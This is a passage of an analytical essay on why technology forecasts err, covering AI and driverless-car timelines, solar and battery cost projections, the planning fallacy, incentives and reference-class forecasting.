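Muehlhauser looked at a larger chart of such predictions and judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year every year. That pattern fits persistent optimism, but different people made the later predictions, and most of their dates are still ahead. The collection is also unrepresentative. About 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011–2012. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it, and predictions of early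 dates are more likely to be published.

Some opinions were more cautious, but they are quoted less often. In a 1973 survey by the British researcher Donald Michie, almost all of the computer scientists correctly expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years. Muehlhauser found that the boldest claims came mainly between 1956 and 1973, and that for some time afterwards few experts saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The evidence of optimism is therefore much stronger for the field's pioneers than for AI researchers in general.

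### Where experts expected too little

By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median AI expert it surveys is substantially underestimating progress. This agrees with the mathematics results in its earlier tournament. The finding is provisional because the later dates in the experts' forecasts have not arrived. An early check is more likely to detect pessimism than optimism, because a score can exceed a forecast before its date, but a shortfall cannot be confirmed until the date passes. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to when a product will be on sale.

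Forecasts for solar power, a physical technology, were too pessimistic about costs. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared 2,905 model projections with actual solar costs between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a fall of 23% and the most optimistic a fall of at most 46%, while the real fall was about 80%.

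The projections came from a limited number of energy models, so they represent far fewer than 2,905 separate judgements. Many were also scenarios, which estimate what would happen under certain policies, and their makers would not call them forecasts. But governments used them to plan, and a few odd assumptions can't easily explain why every projection erred in the same direction.

Japan's experts were too optimistic about one kind of solar cell, while the modellers were too cautious about how far the cost of solar power would fall. In 1987 the experts expected large panels of amorphous silicon, a thin and potentially cheap material, to convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1998. In 1992 they moved the date to 2004, and in 2009 the judges found that this still had not happened. Manufacturers cut the price of solar power mostly by improving ordinary crystalline silicon panels.

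Battery prices, like solar panel prices, fell faster than forecast. A committee of the US National Research Council judged in 2009 that packs for electric cars would become about 35% cheaper by 2020. BloombergNEF, a research firm that surveys battery prices, recorded a fall of 89% between 2010 and 2020. Both cases are famous because the errors were so large, so they do not show that cost forecasts are generally too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, for instance, forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen.

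### Which claims lean which way

| Kind of claim | Direction | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named product or weapon will be ready by a certain year | Optimistic | Carmakers' dates, GAO's assessments, cultured meat | Firm on direction for developers' own dates, weak on the typical size |
| A new product will be widespread or as cheap as its rival | More strongly optimistic | Driverless taxis at scale, price of cultured meat | Fairly firm, but many of the forecasts are open |
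| A technology on a broad expert list will be realised | Optimistic if it must be complete, about neutral if partial success counts | Japan's surveys | Large sample, unclear verdict |
| AI will reach a score on a fixed test | Pessimistic, with exceptions | Benchmark contests and the 2026 expert survey | Moderate for mathematics and exam questions, weak for recognition |
| A technology already in mass production will become cheaper | Pessimistic | Solar power and batteries | Weak, as both are well-known cases |

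The best-supported finding is that developers name dates too early, but the evidence for it comes largely from targets. Removing the targets would leave a much smaller sample, which would probably still lean towards optimism. Members of the public and the crowd in the second Good Judgment tournament also leaned that way, although they weren't selling driverless cars.

Selective publication probably makes the lean towards optimism look larger than it is. An engineer who thought in 2016 that driverless taxis were 50 years away had little reason to announce a date, and someone who thinks a technology is impossible has no date to announce. Collections of dated predictions therefore include too few pessimists and miss some who were wrong. Forecasts of solar costs are less affected because the energy models had to produce a figure for every year.

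There are also far fewer independent cases than forecasts. Hundreds of predictions about cars, meat and human-level AI cover only three technologies, and a single breakthrough or failure can settle most of the predictions about one of them. GAO's programmes and Japan's topics are more varied, but GAO's all have the same customer, and the Japanese judges did not record how early or late each topic was. The evidence supports the conclusion that developers' dates for new products are usually too early, but not a general estimate of the error in years.

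## Why the dates slip

Developers and the public expected driverless cars too soon, while energy modellers underestimated solar power. Each proposed cause fits some of these errors, but no single cause explains them all.

### Proving that failures are rare

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so deaths per mile are very rare, and a company has to drive a long way to show that its cars cause fewer deaths.

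Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of failing in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the company has to drive so far that a car with a failure rate of exactly p would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

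Kalra and Paddock applied this rule in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or 518 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test driving them before release.

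Firms now base their safety claims on events more common than deaths. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost RAND's figure for deaths, but its safety claims use injuries, airbag deployments and serious crashes. It could not have used a test that requires zero deaths, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed someone.

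In the 25.3-million-mile study by Swiss Re and Waymo, the taxis had 90% fewer insurance claims for injuries even when compared with newer human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But all of these arguments depend on the assumption that a car that injures fewer people will also kill fewer. That is likely, though a machine could have a rare fault that is nearly always fatal.

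Before a launch, a company has no such record, so it has to make a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that international rules require one for the approval of automated vehicles and that courts may examine it again after a crash. Waymo's version sets acceptance criteria in advance, such as avoiding incidents and obeying traffic rules, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), BMW's engineers describe the version they used to release a level 3 system that works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The industry had to work out how to make these arguments while building the cars, which probably took time that the announcements of 2016 did not allow for.

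The difficulty of proving safety explains less of the delay than RAND's numbers suggest, because nobody waited for proof. When Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020, it had reported about 65,000 driverless miles, besides millions with a test driver. Even without a failure, those 65,000 miles would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 22,000 miles. The difficulty of proving safety also can't explain why Bill Gates and Andrew Ng were wrong about voice searches, since a misheard search wastes only a few seconds of the user's time.

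### Why a good demonstration comes early

Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its makers double that distance every year. Ten doublings multiply the distance by 1,024, so the car will take ten years to reach one failure every million miles.

| Years after the first demonstration | Miles per failure | Chance of a perfect 20-mile ride |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 99.94% |
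| 10 | 1,024,000 | 99.998% |

A visitor who rides in the first car will almost certainly see a perfect drive, and so will a visitor who rides in a later car ten years on. Neither can tell from one ride that the first car fails a thousand times as often as the later one.

A million miles between driver interventions is a realistic requirement for a higher level of automation. In March 2021, Tesla staff told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the company's cars would need to go one or two million miles between interventions before moving to a higher level, according to an official's memo of the call.

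Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described his experience of this gap to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. In about 2014, a friend at Google's car project gave him a ride around Palo Alto. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He now calls the work that followed a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks his Tesla team got through two or three nines in five years, and that more remained.

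Going from one failure in 1,000 miles to one in a million takes three more nines, so at Karpathy's pace it would take five to seven and a half years. His account is a recollection, and he didn't say what the percentages measured. California's public record of how often drivers take over from the cars they are testing suggests a slightly slower pace. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between these events in the 2015 report, and Waymo's averaged about 30,000 in 2020, which is 4.6 doublings in five years. These figures are rough because companies have some freedom over which events they report.

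Progress may also slow down as failures become rarer, because engineers have fewer of them to learn from. Perrone (2025), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, models this with a curve that engineers use for military equipment:

failure rate = α × (miles driven)^−β

Here α is the initial failure rate and β measures how fast the engineers learn. If β is 0.5, halving the failure rate requires four times as many miles, so a company would have to quadruple its total distance every year to double its reliability every year. One of his examples adjusts the curve for the number of deaths in each fatal crash. In that example, the cars need to drive 4 trillion miles to reach a low enough death rate, which is more than all Americans drive in a year.

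Those numbers are clearly too pessimistic. In the same example, a fleet that had driven 271 million miles would still kill more than one person per million miles, whereas Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury over the whole distance. Perrone, who founded a company that automates vehicles, also estimates when cars will have enough computing power. He again gets a thousandfold gap, or about ten doublings, but assumes each doubling takes two and a half years, for a total of 25 years. The date depends almost entirely on the doubling time, which nobody knows in advance.

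The X-47B passed its main tests before the Navy decided that it wanted a tanker, so the slow progress from demonstration to product doesn't explain why the Navy gave up the aircraft.

### New cities, seasons and enemies

A car's failure rate depends on where it drives. A car that fails once in 100,000 miles on wide, dry streets may fail more often when engineers move it to a foggy city with trams. In California's reports, Waymo's distance between interventions fell from about 30,000 miles in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, probably in part because it did more of its testing in central San Francisco. In a war, the enemy changes the conditions on purpose, as the Marines did when they hid from a camera under a cardboard box.

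Engineers and executives wrongly expected private cars to drive themselves before taxis did. The need for reliability alone does not explain this error, but the difficulty of open conditions does, because only taxis can keep to chosen streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's safety record comes entirely from city roads the company had already mapped.

Recent evidence suggests that new cities are becoming less of an obstacle. Waymo (2026) reported that over its first 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo's injury crash rate differs little between cities, ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. IIHS's independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found larger differences. IIHS is a research institute funded by American insurers,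 and its study covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample was small.

Crash rates also don't reflect much of the work of expanding to a new city. Waymo removes the driver only when it considers a city ready, so most of the difficulty comes during months of mapping and supervised testing, before any driverless miles are counted. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) is one attempt to shorten that stage by adapting the software without recordings of local drivers.

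*Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) blames the industry for assuming that streets could stay as they were. Earlier changes in transport came with new infrastructure, such as canals, railways and airports. Brooks, a roboticist, thinks driverless cars could have arrived much sooner if cities had put equipment in the roads to guide them. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, and Waymo has since expanded to more than a dozen cities on ordinary streets.

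Brooks also mentions driverless trains, which have carried passengers at airports for decades but are still uncommon elsewhere. Open conditions cannot explain this, because the trains run on their own tracks, where almost nothing unexpected happens. Operators need a reason to pay for new trains, signals and platforms even when the technology works.

### The years after the technology works

A company with a working vehicle still needs permits, insurance, depots and customers. Forecasters who ask only when the technology will be ready leave out the time all of this takes.

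Regulators have usually caused delays of months rather than years. In December 2022, Waymo asked California for permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, and it got permission in August 2023. Insurers' problem takes longer to solve, because they set prices from past claims and autonomous vehicles have few. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* deals with how much weight an insurer should give to claims from familiar conditions when the cars move into new ones.

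Cost may matter more than either. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans as well as the 20,000 Jaguars it had announced that spring, but at the end of 2025 its fleet had only about 3,000 vehicles. Carmakers were evidently willing to supply far more. Karpathy told Patel he thought Waymo had so few cars because they did not yet pay for themselves, although he admitted he knew nothing specific about its system. Waymo may also have held back because the software was not ready for more places, so we can't tell from the size of the fleet which cause was more important.

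Military procurement is slower still. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money, so even a finished drone may have to wait that long for a contract. GAO's average of 11 years from the start of a major programme to the first usable units includes years of reviews, tests and changes of plan as well as development. The Defense Science Board found that the services may underuse systems even after receiving them.

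The law allowed driverless cars in Arizona and Germany before the cars were ready. Arizona is a good test of how much regulation matters, because it had almost no rules that would delay a driverless service. Its governor invited companies to test self-driving cars there in 2015, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs until October 2020. Germany legalised level 4 vehicles in approved areas in 2021, but five years later no carmaker sells one there.

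### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have found that people underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. They argued that people imagine the steps of their plan without considering how such plans usually turn out.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross ran the best-known experiment and published it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses, and also when they would finish if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible.

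| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. On average, they took longer than they had expected to take if everything went wrong. In another experiment in the same paper, students predicted when they would finish a shorter assignment. About 60% met their prediction if the researchers first made them use their past experience to describe how the work was likely to go, compared with about 30% without that step.

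The experiment resembles a carmaker's forecast in some ways. An engineer can list the remaining tasks, such as better sensors and more testing, but not the problems that nobody has encountered yet. However, a thesis takes one student a few weeks, while a driverless car takes thousands of people many years, so the errors may differ in size.

Buehler and his colleagues also found that people did not underestimate how long others would take. Members of the public and IHS's analysts were not predicting their own work, so the planning fallacy can't explain why they were too optimistic about driverless cars.

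The economist John Quiggin tried to work out why he had been too optimistic about self-driving vehicles. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021), he explained that the successful desert trials had misled him because they solved only the easiest part of the problem. He also disliked driving and was approaching an age at which a driverless car would be very convenient. Once he had taken a position on his blog, he tended to defend it. These are his guesses about his own mind, but they show how an outsider with no money at stake can be too optimistic.

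### Incentives and selection

A start-up that says its product is 15 years away will struggle to raise money. A programme office that gives a late date may lose its budget to one that gives an early date. A manager in either can give an early date without lying, by choosing the most hopeful of several honest estimates.

Outsiders rarely see a firm's private estimates, so this is hard to catch. Tesla is one of the few cases where public and private accounts can be compared. In January 2021 Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. Two months later, Tesla staff told California officials that one of his claims about self-driving did not match engineering reality, according to the same memo that mentions one or two million miles. The staff may have been cautious because they were speaking to a regulator,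 but the two accounts differ greatly.

Karpathy, speaking of AI in general rather than cars, told Patel that many of the short timelines he sees come from fundraising and the wish for attention. McKinsey found that start-ups expected self-driving on highways sooner than established firms did, which also fits this explanation. But incentives only partly explain the Army's experience with Future Combat Systems. The Army had every reason to promise results, but Congress, which had no product to sell, set the date for unmanned vehicles.

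Published dates could be too early even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased, because only those who expect the technology soon might publish a date. Suppose that in 2016 a large group of engineers estimated when driverless taxis would be common, that their answers were spread evenly from 2018 to 2042, and that the true date turned out to be 2030, the group's average. If only those who expected the taxis by 2024 announced a date, the published forecasts would average 2021 and all would be too early.

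Some sceptics do publish dates, as Brooks did in 2018. This kind of selection best explains optimism in collections of press releases. It explains much less in surveys such as Underwood's, where the organisers asked every respondent for a date and the answers were still too optimistic about private cars.

### Why some forecasts are too late

People also make the opposite mistake, because they find exponential growth hard to imagine. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. At the same growth rate it would reach about 22,000, but about two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of that.

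The car that doubles its distance between failures every year can lead people into both kinds of error. A visitor who sees the first demonstration may think the car is nearly finished, although it needs ten more years. Five years later, the car has improved from 1,000 miles per failure to 32,000, an average gain of 6,200 miles a year. An analyst who extends that gain in a straight line would predict that the car needs about 160 more years to reach a million miles, when it needs only five.

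This may be why some observers dismissed driverless taxis after Cruise and Argo closed, shortly before Waymo's service grew tenfold. It also fits the energy models that projected solar costs would fall slowly. But assuming that exponential growth will continue doesn't solve the problem. Pentagon planners made that assumption about processor speeds in 2001, just before the trend ended.

Forecasters also miss methods that nobody has developed yet. An engineer in 2010 could have made a sensible list of the remaining problems in image recognition and estimated a date for each. Two years later, neural networks solved many of them at once. A new method can speed up a physical product too, but the product still needs testing, factories and customers. That may be why the most overly pessimistic forecasts in recognition and AI were about test scores.

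### Remedies

The most developed remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster first ignores the details of the project and collects similar projects that have already finished or failed. The forecaster then starts from the spread of their results and adjusts it only for good reasons.

Kahneman used to explain the idea with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he was in a group that expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. When he asked the group's curriculum expert about similar groups, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's group carried on with its plan anyway and took eight more years.

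Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, turned the method into a routine procedure for transport projects. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the planned and actual costs of 258 projects. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Britain's Department for Transport began using this kind of evidence in 2004. Under its guidance, railway planners had to add 40% to their estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

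One of the first projects to use the method was a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected to spend £320 million, including £64 million for surprises. Based on the reference class, a budget of £357 million had an even chance of being enough, and one of about £400 million had an 80% chance. The city later combined parts of two planned lines. The tram that opened in 2014 was shorter than intended and cost £776 million, against a budget of £545 million. The forecast was right that the promoters' estimate was too low, but it could not prevent contract disputes and changes of plan.

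Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke ran a fairer test in 2016. They applied three forecasting methods to 24 completed projects, mostly in construction, and compared the forecasts with the results. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and duration, and it worked best when the earlier projects it drew on closely resembled the new one.

No carmaker or defence ministry appears to have published a date for autonomy that it produced this way. Past launches give an idea of what such a forecast would look like. Here, a promise that names only a year is treated as due at the end of that year.

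| First driverless service | Promised wait, in years | Actual wait, in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from 2012 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Baidu, from 2017 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| General Motors, from 2017 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Aurora, from 2021 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Tesla in Austin, from 2025 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The median ratio is 1.6, by coincidence the same as for the students' theses. On that basis, a company that promises its first driverless service in two years should expect to need a little over three. But the table includes only companies that launched a service. Adding Ford, which never did, raises the median to 1.9, and adding more failures would raise it further. Five or six cases are also too few to show how wide the range should be. The Pentagon has more cases to draw on, because GAO has followed dozens of its programmes.

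When a technology is new, it is difficult to choose which past technologies to compare it with. Brooks in effect compared driverless cars with canals and railways, and concluded that the cars would need new infrastructure. A comparison with earlier software would have suggested that driverless cars could spread within a few years. Both comparisons would have been poor guides to Waymo's growth.

The other remedy is to revise forecasts often. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from Philip Tetlock's four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts, while the least accurate mostly stuck to their first answer or made rare, large changes. The study does not prove that revising made them accurate, since good forecasters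 may follow the news more closely.

In the two Wharton tournaments, forecasters frequently revised their predictions about autonomous vehicles, which usually improved the crowd's forecasts. Part of the improvement came from the approaching deadline, because a question about July is easier to answer in June than in January. A carmaker that has to choose a factory site ten years ahead cannot wait for those later forecasts.

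Revising a date helps only if the forecaster learns from the error. McKinsey's respondents mostly pushed their dates back as time passed, and IHS's revisions made its sales forecast worse.
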